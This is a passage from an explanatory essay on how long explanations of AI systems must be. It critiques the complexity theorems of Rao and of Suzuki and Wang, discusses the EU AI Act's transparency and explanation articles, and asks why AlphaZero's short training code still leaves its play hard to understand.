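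The rule on its own takes a few hundred bits at most. If every input is equally likely, the rule fails on about one input in 1.1 million. So an explanation can be 21.5 million bits simpler than the system and still be right on almost every input.

The curve for this function falls nearly to zero within the first few hundred bits. After that, it falls very slowly, because each further exception takes 20-odd bits to record and corrects one input in 1.1 trillion. Rao has a theorem that extra length brings diminishing returns beyond some threshold, and reads it as support for choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the theorem does not specify the threshold, and it is trivially true for any system of finite complexity if the threshold is K(f), where the error is already zero.

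The worst-case error doesn't show how good the rule is. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the rule's worst-case error is 1, the same as for a rule that is wrong on every input.

Whether such rare exceptions matter for safety depends partly on how often people use the system and how much harm one wrong answer does. A system that handled a billion random inputs a day would meet about 900 exceptions daily. That would be acceptable in a spam filter but not in a machine that sets drug doses. Testing gives limited protection, because someone who tried a million random inputs would have a 40% chance of meeting no exceptions.

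Exceptions matter most when someone can look for them or has planted them. Suppose the function follows its rule everywhere except on one secret input, which unlocks a door. Recording this exception adds only about 40 bits to a complete explanation, and random testing would almost certainly miss it. But it may be far more dangerous than a million harmless glitches that add 21.5 million bits, so the size of the complexity gap is a poor guide to the danger.

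The theorem also depends on Rao's requirement that an explanation predict an output for every input. Without that requirement, a simpler explanation can avoid being wrong by leaving some outputs unspecified. For example, "The function follows the first bit on all but a million inputs" is short and entirely true, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. An engineer might similarly prove that a controller never opens a valve above a certain pressure, without being able to predict what it does below that pressure.

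### How hard random functions are to explain

Functions with no rule behind them are a harder case. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs and records heads as yes and tails as no. The complete table of answers takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao's theorem on random functions states that, with high probability, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. If so, leaving out slightly more than n bits of the table would lower accuracy from 100% to at most 75%.

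This cannot be right. When n is 20, the table has 1,048,576 entries. Someone could store the first 60% of them, about 629,000 bits, and answer every other input with whichever answer is more common among the remaining entries. The stored part is always right and the guess is right at least half the time, so this explanation is right on at least 80% of inputs. By Rao's theorem, no explanation of that length should do better than 75%.

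The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao shows that the chance of any fixed explanation matching a random function on three quarters of the inputs is at most e to the power −2ⁿ/8, which is about 2 to the power −0.18 × 2ⁿ. Rao then applies the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one explanation succeeding is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are almost 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations of up to k bits, so the sum stays small only while k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. When n is 20, the proof works up to about 189,000 bits. Rao applies it up to more than a million bits, where the sum is far above 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

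Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the correct threshold. The rate–distortion function is the smallest number of bits that keeps the error of a lossy description below a given level. For fair coin tosses, if a fraction δ of the answers may be wrong, it equals

1 + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

bits per toss. At δ = 1/4 this comes to about 0.189, so for n = 20 the threshold is about 198,000 bits. With noticeably fewer bits, hardly any random function has an explanation that is right 75% of the time. With slightly more, every function has one.

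A simple scheme shows where the saving comes from. It divides the inputs into groups of three and stores one bit per group, the more common answer. In a quarter of the groups all three answers agree, so the stored bit is right for all three. In the rest it is right for two of the three. The scheme is therefore right for 75% of inputs on average and uses about 350,000 bits. Cleverer schemes with larger groups come close to 198,000 bits.

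Rao's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because a random function has no explanation that is both short and accurate. For 20-bit inputs, an explanation that is 90% accurate needs about 557,000 bits, and one that is 99% accurate needs about 964,000, nearly as many as the whole table. For 40-bit inputs, even 75% accuracy requires about 207 billion bits.

How much this matters for AI depends on how closely AI systems resemble random functions. Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like random functions in some regions of their input space, which is possible. But a whole system can't behave this way, because its file is too small. The 7-billion-weight model takes up 56 billion bits, while a typical random yes/no function on 36-bit inputs (about five characters of text) needs about 69 billion. A model that accepts whole pages must therefore produce nearly all its answers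 from regularities of some kind, though there may still be far too many for a person to learn.

Rao also tries to connect rate–distortion theory to individual systems, with a theorem that κ_f(δ) is at least the rate–distortion function of f. But Shannon's function describes a source that produces objects at random. For a single fixed system, Rao defines it as the fewest bits that represent f with an error of at most δ, which is almost the same as the definition of κ_f(δ). So the theorem gives no independent way to calculate how long an explanation of a particular network must be.

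### Explaining one region at a time

Rao obtains more encouraging results for Lipschitz continuous systems, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. An explanation can approximate such a system by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and storing one output for each cube. If every input runs from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the explanation may be off by up to 0.05, Rao's construction needs 225 cubes for two inputs and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

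These numbers are upper limits. For example, the average of ten inputs is smooth in the same sense, but one line describes it exactly. Rao also states a lower limit on the error of any short explanation of any smooth function, and the average is a counterexample to that too. The error in the proof is to treat the most a smooth function can vary within a region as the least it must vary. Some smooth functions of many inputs do need enormous descriptions, but we cannot tell from smoothness alone whether a given system is one of them.

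A local explanation has to work only near one input. Suppose a lender's credit score moves by at most one point for every €100 of income, and an explanation may be off by up to five points. A single number then covers all incomes within €500 of the applicant's, provided everything else stays the same. Rao shows that the number of bits needed to store such a number grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The result is correct for small neighbourhoods.

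Rao claims the same logarithmic limit for large neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out most of the program's length. It divides the neighbourhood into smaller balls and describes a program that finds the ball containing an input and returns the value for that ball. Rao counts the bits for the radius, the precision and the smoothness, but none for the values themselves, which the program also needs. With ten input variables and a neighbourhood ten times too wide for a single value, there may be around ten billion values.

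A large neighbourhood can still have a short explanation if the system behaves simply there. LIME, a widely used method that Rao mentions, fits a simple formula to a system's answers for inputs close to the one being explained. If the answers lie near a straight line, a few coefficients replace billions of stored values. Smoothness does not guarantee that they will lie near one, so someone has to check for each system and region.

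The function with a million exceptions has excellent local explanations. Each input has a neighbourhood made up of itself and the 40 inputs that differ from it in one bit. Only about one neighbourhood in 27,000 contains an exception, and the one-line rule is exactly right in all the others.

Real inputs also tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most combinations of a thousand pixel values, for example, look like static rather than a recognisable photograph. Rao proves that if the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, the length of an explanation depends on the dimension of the surface. For thousand-dimensional data close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in that length falls from 1,000 to 10.

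That is a huge reduction, but the explanation may still be too large for anyone to understand. With an error of 0.1 and an exponent of 10, it needs 10¹⁰ pieces. Rao's construction also contains a factor that the final formula omits as a constant. For a thousand dimensions and L = 1, this factor multiplies the number of pieces by another 10¹⁵. The proof also assumes that the system is smooth, or that a smooth function can approximate it with negligible error. This assumption fails for a system whose answers change abruptly.

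The result also covers only the average error on inputs that normally occur. The explanation may be completely wrong away from the surface. That doesn't matter to someone sorting holiday photographs, but it does matter when an attacker can choose an image that no camera would produce.

### The regulatory trilemma

Rao concludes from these theorems that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao argues that a system with unrestricted capabilities can be far more complex than anything people can understand. Any explanation simple enough for people to understand must then contain some error, and Rao says this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

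The theorem that Rao cites for this last step gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs. This bound does not grow with the gap in complexity between the system and the explanation. If a system reports scores to two decimal places, the bound is 0.01 whether the explanation is a thousand bits too short or a trillion. The bound is zero when outputs can be arbitrarily close together.

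The average error can even shrink as the gap grows. In a version of the earlier example with 60-bit inputs and a billion exceptions, a complete explanation takes about 31.5 billion bits, nearly 1,500 times as many as before, but the one-line rule fails on only one input in 1.15 billion.

A later theorem in the paper gives a bound that grows with the system's complexity, but its proof contains a sign error. The proof first assumes that the smallest difference between outputs shrinks as the system becomes more complex, then treats that difference as growing. With the sign corrected, the bound becomes weaker as complexity increases.

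The trilemma also needs a link between capability and complexity. Rao notes that the complexity of an unrestricted system can be arbitrarily large, but it doesn't follow that a highly capable system must be complex. Suzuki and Wang's inequality is an attempt to supply that link.

One version of the trilemma is sound and follows directly from the Complexity Gap Theorem. If a regulator demanded a document that correctly predicts every output of a system, and the system's complexity exceeded what people can read, no developer could comply. Regulators who accept occasional mistakes need to know how large the error has to be, which the trilemma does not establish.

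Rao's practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. Rao defines a system's feasibility region as all the combinations of length and error that some explanation achieves. No one can obey a rule that demands a combination outside this region. Rao therefore recommends that regulators state how long an explanation may be and how much error they will accept, with stricter error limits for riskier uses. Rao also recommends separate requirements for each purpose, since an auditor and a customer care about different inputs and different mistakes. A government that cannot get the accuracy it wants at a readable length can restrict the complexity of the systems it allows, accept more error, or give up on explanations that people can read.

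Rao also recommends that regulators assess whether a requirement is feasible before imposing it. A developer can show that it is feasible by producing a suitable explanation, but showing that it is infeasible is much harder. The least complexity κ_f(δ) never exceeds K(f), so a proof that every acceptable explanation needs more than n bits would also prove that K(f) is above n. Chaitin's limit rules out such a proof once n passes Shen's rough ceiling of 100,000 bits, the information in some 20,000 words of prose. If a rule allows explanations longer than that, no one can prove with ordinary mathematics that a given system is unable to meet it.

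### What the EU's AI Act requires

Rao suggests that some existing rules may demand the impossible. The main example is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Rao argues that people cannot have both accurate systems and interpretable outputs unless the law acknowledges a trade-off. Rao makes similar criticisms of financial rules in the United States and Singapore, and of American guidance on medical devices.

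The wording of Article 13 is milder than this criticism implies. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring program. The developer must also supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". "Complete" describes the information in these instructions, not an explanation of the system. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. The items on explaining and interpreting the system's output both begin with "where applicable".

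A developer can provide all this without predicting the system's output on every input. Article 13 sets no maximum length or error for an explanation, so it does not specify a combination of the two that could fall outside Rao's feasibility region. It can fairly be criticised as vague, since courts and standards bodies must decide much of what "sufficiently" and "appropriate" mean, but that vagueness does not make it mathematically impossible to satisfy.

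Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's version of the text. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

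This is a right to a local and partial explanation, covering only the main elements of one decision, so the Complexity Gap Theorem does not rule it out. An explanation can still fail to be meaningful if it names the wrong elements. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A refused borrower would then need to know which facts decided the outcome, and perhaps what would have changed it. That requires greater accuracy about one case, but not an account of how the lender's system treats everyone else.

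The two articles apply from different dates. Most of the Act's provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products such as medical devices.

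Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether anyone can rely on it yet, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to the Annex III uses until December 2027.

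The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. On a plain reading, a private bank that keeps using an old, unchanged credit-scoring system may never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, although other EU law, such as data protection rules, may still entitle them to one.

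## Suzuki and Wang's inequality linking performance to explanation length

Rao's trilemma needs a reason why a capable system must also be complex. Suzuki and Wang supply one in their 2026 paper, where they prove that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have a short complete explanation. The result holds, but the explanation has to be long because of the number of arbitrary facts the system knows, and skill at reasoning need not add much length.

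### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma, because a system and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions:

- **Complex environment:** no short rule leads from the inputs to the correct outputs.
- **Good performance:** the system gives the correct outputs a high probability.
- **Interpretable explanation:** people can understand the explanation.
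- **Complete fidelity:** anyone can calculate from the explanation, as precisely as they like, the probability the system gives to each output.

Dropping any one of them makes the other three easy to meet. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Suzuki and Wang give the example of a chatbot that replies "I am an AI" to every question. One line explains it completely, but the chatbot is useless. A program that only has to repeat the user's words also has a one-line explanation, and it performs perfectly because the task is simple. A real chatbot can name the capital of Japan. Its code and weights explain it completely, but nobody can read them. Methods such as LIME give up fidelity instead.

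The theorem needs a number for each condition. Suppose the environment supplies a question x and its correct answer y, and the system gives that answer the probability Q(y | x). Performance is the log loss, −log₂ Q(y | x). This is zero if the system is certain of the correct answer, one bit if it gives it a probability of one half, and three bits for one eighth. The environment's complexity is K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that prints the answer when given the question. For a complete explanation of ℓ bits, the inequality is

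−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer. The logarithmic term is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. The same inequality holds for averages over many questions.

### A message in two parts

To see why the inequality holds, imagine a sender who wants to tell a receiver the correct answer to a question they both already have. The sender first transmits the explanation, which the receiver uses to calculate the probability that the system gives to each possible answer.

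The receiver then arranges the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1, in an order agreed beforehand, and gives each a segment as long as its probability. The sender identifies the correct answer by transmitting enough binary digits to locate its segment. A segment of length one eighth takes about three digits, and in general the number of digits is close to the log loss. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a classic version, the Shannon–Fano code, which always stays within one digit of the log loss. Suzuki and Wang allow up to four extra digits because their receiver knows the probabilities only approximately.

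The two parts of the message, together with a fixed decoding program, form a program that prints the correct answer when given the question. That program cannot be shorter than K(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the second part begins.

The decoder in the published proof has a small fault. It goes through the candidate answers one at a time and gets stuck on any with probability zero, because it waits for an estimate to become positive, which never happens. A decoder that works on all the candidates in parallel avoids this, so the theorem still holds.

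### How little one answer demands

An answer's complexity, like that of any string, can exceed its length only slightly. A 500-word answer has about 2,800 characters, or 20,000 bits at 7 bits each. For a question with such an answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a page, and for a yes/no question it requires practically nothing. Averaging over many separate questions doesn't raise the requirement, because the average cannot exceed the typical length of an answer.

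Explanations this short do exist. If the system is certain of its answer to a question, then a statement that it gives that answer to that question is a complete local explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition. The statement predicts the output perfectly but gives no reason for it.

Suzuki and Wang write that large AI systems usually face environments whose complexity is unavoidable. But when the environment consists of single exchanges, its complexity in their sense is thousands of bits, while even a small model's weights are billions of bits. The inequality becomes strong only when it covers many questions at once.

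### A million facts

Their definitions allow this, because an input can be anything that a computer can store. Suppose the input is a list of a million yes/no questions and the output is the list of correct answers, each decided by a coin toss. The list of answers then almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, even for someone who has the questions. A system that gives all the correct answers with certainty has a log loss of zero, so its complete explanation must be about a million bits long.

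A direct count gives the same result. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and a complete explanation of such a system identifies exactly one of them. There are far fewer short explanations than lists, so nearly all the lists need explanations of about a million bits.

The count also avoids a problem with the constant c, which includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. Suzuki and Wang want to allow explanations in ordinary language, and the programs that process English best are language models with billions of weights. With an interpreter of that size, c could be far more than a million bits, and the inequality would then hold for an explanation of any length. The count works for an interpreter of any size, as long as the interpreter is chosen before the coin tosses.

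The inequality also applies to systems that know only some of the facts. Suppose a system answers a certain share of the questions correctly and gives each of its answers that share as its probability. Leaving out the constant and the logarithmic term, the limits are:

| Share of answers correct | Total log loss (bits) | Least length of a complete explanation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
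| 75% | 811,000 | 189,000 |
| 90% | 469,000 | 531,000 |
| 99% | 81,000 | 919,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The last column agrees with the rate–distortion function for coin tosses.

Suzuki and Wang prove their theorem only for complete explanations and leave inexact ones to future work. However, an inexact explanation that makes a prediction for every answer is itself a system in their sense, and it explains itself completely, so the table applies to it too. A 189,000-bit explanation of the system that knows all million facts can correctly predict at most about 75% of the system's answers.

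A million bits fill about two books of 100,000 words, which a person could read in a few days. But a system might store the birth dates of a hundred million people. Dates spread over a century take about 15 bits each, so a complete explanation would need around 1.5 billion bits, and reading it as prose would take more than two years without a break. Nobody could take in a complete explanation of a system that stores enough information of this kind.

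### Stored facts and methods of reasoning

A telephone directory is just as impossible to learn in full, but nobody finds it mysterious. A complete explanation of a directory service has to contain all the numbers, but most people only want to know that it looks up the name in the directory. Anyone who has the same directory can use that short explanation to predict every answer. Similarly, an inspector could check a system's facts against reference works without learning them.

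Methods of reasoning can be far more compact. The answers to a million additions of ten-digit numbers take up more than 30 million bits, but a short program can compute them all from the questions. The conditional complexity of the answers given the questions is therefore a few hundred bits at most, so the inequality permits a very short explanation of a system that adds perfectly.

The inequality also allows short explanations of skills that people find much harder. Suppose a system always finds the prime factors of 600-digit numbers. A short program that tries every possible divisor in turn would give the same answers, so it is a complete explanation of the system's behaviour. But nobody could wait for that program to finish, and it gives no clue to how the system finds the factors so quickly.

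The inequality therefore allows a system that far exceeds people at reasoning but knows few arbitrary facts to have a short complete explanation. Such a system might still need a long one for another reason, such as making many irregular errors, which a complete explanation must also reproduce.

Trained networks do not separate facts from methods so neatly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of language models to remove memorised material. They sorted components of the weights by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's error changes when the weights change. The edit consistently damaged the models' recall of facts but preserved general logical reasoning and the ability to find a fact in a text supplied with the question.

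But arithmetic suffered along with recall, even though arithmetic has a short description. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both rely on specialised parts of the weights instead of general-purpose mechanisms. If so, a model may do arithmetic in a far more complicated way than necessary, and an explanation of its internal workings could be long even where an explanation of its behaviour is short.

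### When the answers are partly random

The inequality constrains the explanation only if the answers' complexity is greater than the log loss. Suppose a system must predict a million future tosses of a fair coin. The results will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, but any system's expected log loss is also at least a million bits, so the loss alone satisfies the inequality. A system that gives heads and tails equal probability does as well as possible, and "every toss is fifty-fifty" explains it completely.

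Ordinary writing is partly like this. Most questions have many good answers in different words, and no system can predict which wording a particular person will choose. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, even an excellent predictor would have a loss of about 2,800 bits on a page of 2,800 characters. The page's complexity may be only a little higher than that, in which case the inequality sets only a low minimum for the explanation's length.

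Suzuki and Wang anticipate this worry. The lowest possible average loss is the environment's entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability of every answer. If the average complexity of the answers were always about equal to the entropy, the theorem would have no consequences for explanations.

They reply in Proposition 7, in the appendix, by proving that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. They imagine an environment where the input is always empty and the correct output is always the same highly complex string. The output is certain, so its entropy is zero, but its complexity can be as high as they like. Grünwald and Vitányi had similarly observed that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, although each message can be arbitrarily complex.

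This answers the objection in principle, but an environment with a single question is very different from a chatbot's. The example works for the same reason as the million facts, where the coin tosses are over and the answers are fixed. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the average complexity of outcomes from a computable probability distribution exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. So the inequality can require a long explanation of a nearly optimal system only if the rule that assigns probabilities to answers is itself complex. For human conversation it probably is, because the rule would have to include many settled facts about the world.

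### Why the environment's own rule is the wrong measure

Suzuki and Wang considered and rejected a seemingly simpler measure of the environment, the complexity of that rule. They first show that if a system's complete explanation is shorter than the rule's complexity by more than a constant, the system's probabilities must differ from the true ones. Its average loss is then above the minimum, but the proof does not show by how much.

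The difference can be negligible. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple rule that spreads probability over infinitely many outputs, then move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that is enormously complex. Anyone who had the new rule could find that complex output by comparing the two rules, output by output, until one showed a higher probability, so the new rule must be about as complex as that output. Yet a system that follows the old rule has almost the lowest possible loss.

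Nearly all the complexity of the yes/no function with a million exceptions also came from details that hardly ever matter. Suzuki and Wang avoid this problem by averaging the complexity of the correct answers, since an answer that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average.

### Shortness as a stand-in for interpretability

Suzuki and Wang assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, without defining interpretability itself. They therefore only have to show that no complete explanation is short.

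Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation can't escape the inequality by being regular and therefore easy to follow, because it would then have a short equivalent, which the inequality also rules out. A richer alphabet doesn't help much either. By their count, an ordinary keyboard character carries up to 7 bits and a Unicode character up to 32. A million bits might therefore fit into about 31,000 Unicode characters instead of 143,000 keyboard characters, but each character would be harder to take in.

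The weaker premise is that the environment is complex enough. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of calculating its complexity. They hypothesize that a short program that generates text well probably does not exist, because programs generated text poorly until large language models arrived. This is persuasive for a system that has to know a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about skills, because a short program may exist that people have failed to find.

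### Limits on computing time

Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that their theorem ignores computing time, which is why trial division counts as an explanation of the factoring system. They note that today's leading kinds of model reuse their weights many times, so they do more computing than their size suggests. They propose studying environments in which finding the correct answer takes at least a certain amount of computing.

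In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a similar two-part sum, but consider only programs that finish within a given number of steps. They choose the program that minimizes the sum of its length and expected log loss, and call its length epiplexity. They use epiplexity to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in the data.

The best program can be longer when time is limited. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. With unlimited time, one can predict any later state by applying the rules repeatedly. Someone with less time does better to learn which shapes recur and how they move and interact, which takes longer to describe than the rules. Similarly, the shortcuts used by a system that reasons quickly could need a much longer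 explanation than the slow method that gives the same answers.

A time limit doesn't always have this effect. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small secret number into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, a fast observer who lacks the secret number finds almost no structure in the sequence, so nearly all of it counts as noise. The best fast predictor has a high loss but a short description.

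Their general guarantee of structure is also weak. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits of data, that logarithm is only about 30. They call this amount very modest, far below the growth they see in some natural data. So we still lack a proof that fast, skilful reasoning must have a long description.

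### Explaining the parts that matter

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people usually have to give up complete fidelity, since they can't simplify the environment and don't want to lose performance or interpretability. They advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They want companies and public bodies to design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

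Suzuki and Wang allow an exception where a simpler model performs well enough. For example, a lender could replace its neural network with a short table of points and explain it fully to every applicant, though the table would probably predict repayment somewhat less accurately.

The advice is sensible, but the inequality doesn't show which parts matter or how accurately a short explanation can cover them. When a system has stored a vast number of facts, those facts are often the easiest part to leave out of an explanation. For instance, engineers might prove that a prescribing system never exceeds the maximum dose in the official tables, and state this in one sentence however many drugs the system covers.

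## Go and chess programs: short training code, play that is hard to explain

Suzuki and Wang's inequality requires a long explanation only for systems that store many arbitrary facts. A program that plays Go or chess needs almost none, because good play follows entirely from rules that fit on a page or two. Yet the best programs beat every human player with moves that experts struggle to explain, so something other than stored facts must make these programs hard to understand.

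Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Students read and understand such code. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them and repeat each step of the calculation, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go program prefers one move to another.

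Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play would take. The rules also have a long tail, meaning that someone who had learned any small number of them would still gain a lot from the rest. People who write Go manuals have long tried to condense the game and have mostly failed.

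If the tail is as heavy as Lillicrap and Kording think, a one-line account of Go would get a great deal wrong, and so would a book-length one. By contrast, one line predicted the yes/no function almost perfectly, despite its million exceptions. But Lillicrap and Kording do not measure the tail, so they leave open how accurate a good book could be.

One demanding test of understanding would be whether engineers had an intermediate language for describing good play, precise enough to write a strong Go program in it without any training. Making networks smaller has not produced such a language. By 2019 engineers had shrunk networks that recognise everyday images to about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 8 bits each, that is less information than two 100,000-word books contain, but people still could not understand the networks.

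Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise researchers to study how a network learns instead of what it has learned. The network's layout, training objective and learning rule can all be written in short formulas, and someone who knows them can build variants and predict what some changes will do. Lillicrap and Kording give neuroscientists the same advice about the brain.

A program's training objective can explain some of its play. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, sometimes gave away points late in a game it was winning. Commentators found this odd, but the objective explains it, because training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. The same objective doesn't explain why move 37 of the second game against Lee helped AlphaGo win. The move was so unusual that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid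 social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

### What the training code does to the complexity argument

A training program that runs twice on the same data, with the same random numbers, produces the same weights both times. This gives an upper limit on their complexity:

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of random seeds + a small term for joining the parts

A random seed is a short number that a pseudorandom generator uses to compute all the random choices in training. The limit is rarely useful for language models, because their training text is usually far larger than the weights file.

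AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Since AlphaZero generates its own data, the data term disappears. Its chess network has more than 20 million weights, which take up over 160 million bits at 8 bits each. If a self-contained training program, including the rules of chess, runs to 5,000 lines of 40 characters, it takes up 1.4 million bits at 7 bits a character, less than a hundredth of the size of the weights file.

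There are two complications. Computers round their results, so the weights come out slightly different if the machines add up numbers in a different order. And if the random numbers come from a physical source instead of a seed, an exact description has to list them all. An engineer who wants a short description can avoid both problems by fixing the order and the seed before training begins.

A self-play program trained in this way has a complete explanation that a programmer could read in a week or two. So an exact explanation of a superhuman system can be short enough for a person to read, at least when the system plays a single game. Perfect play has an even shorter description, a one-page program that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and chooses the best. Like trial division, though, this program would take far too long to run.

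Yet nobody who asks why AlphaZero moved its bishop would accept the training code as an answer. To get from the code to the move, they would have to carry out the training. They could not do this by hand, and doing it on a computer would only give them another copy of AlphaZero. Low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough to make a system comprehensible, yet Rao's interpretability class would include AlphaZero if the class's limit were two million bits.

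Lillicrap and Kording write that networks which play Go well reflect the complexity of the game. But Go has very little complexity in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can specify its rules. They say that the instantaneous evaluation of a position has no known compact form. With unlimited time, a short program could evaluate any position by searching every continuation. Their other example is knowledge about balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this out from a page of rules. A network that knows about balloons may therefore be hard to describe however much time the reader has.

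### Counting time and the difficulty of discovery

Finzi and colleagues remark that it is surprisingly tricky to say where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully increase the Kolmogorov complexity of its input. By that measure, millions of games of self-play added almost nothing. Yet they added something useful for playing chess, which several other measures try to capture by taking computing time into account.

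The simplest is time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If t is large enough for the whole training run, the training code counts as such a program, and the complexity of the weights is at most 1.4 million bits in the example. If t allows only a few seconds, the training code takes too long, and the shortest known description is roughly the weights file itself. For a person reading an explanation, t is very small because people can carry out so few steps.

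Whether AlphaZero counts as simple depends on how heavily a measure of complexity weights running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A training run of 10²³ steps would then add only about 76 bits, so AlphaZero would still count as simple.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced logical depth in 1988. An object's depth is the least time a program needs to print it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The string "01" repeated a million times is shallow, and so is a record of fair coin tosses, because a print command produces it at once. An object is deep if a short program can print it but every such program takes a long time to run. AlphaZero's weights seem deep, because the training code is the only known short program that produces them, though nobody has proved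 that there isn't a faster short program.

Bennett also showed that a quick calculation cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. So if AlphaZero's weights are deep, any explanation from which someone could quickly recover them must also be deep. Such an explanation might be pleasant to read, but a person or machine would need a very long calculation to produce it.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, whose caution about Kolmogorov complexity Yampolskiy quoted, defined k-incomprehensibility to measure the work of finding an explanation, whereas depth concerns the work of using one. The value of k reflects how hard it is to get from a string to its best explanation, using Levin's combination of program length and time. The explanation must account for the whole string by a pattern instead of listing parts of it. They applied the measure to letter series of the kind found in intelligence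 tests. Most people continue a, c, e, g without effort. The series o, t, t, f, f, s, s is much harder, though for an English speaker its rule, the first letters of one, two, three and so on, is just as short.

AlphaZero's engineers already have a short explanation of its play in the training code they wrote, but that explanation takes too long to use. Chess players want an explanation they can apply at the board, which could be much longer than the code. Nobody knows how hard such an explanation would be to find or how accurate it could be.

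### Whether intelligence has a compact theory

Before self-play programs mastered Go and chess, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or consist of many special tricks. They noted that some learning algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python and, given enough data, predict any source at least as well as any other computable method. But those algorithms need infinite computing power, so they don't show that a practical method can be simple.

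Salamon and colleagues looked to animals for evidence about practical methods. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species, and complex learning evolved separately in the octopus's relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, no simple mutation could add much to it, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the numbers in the second half. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

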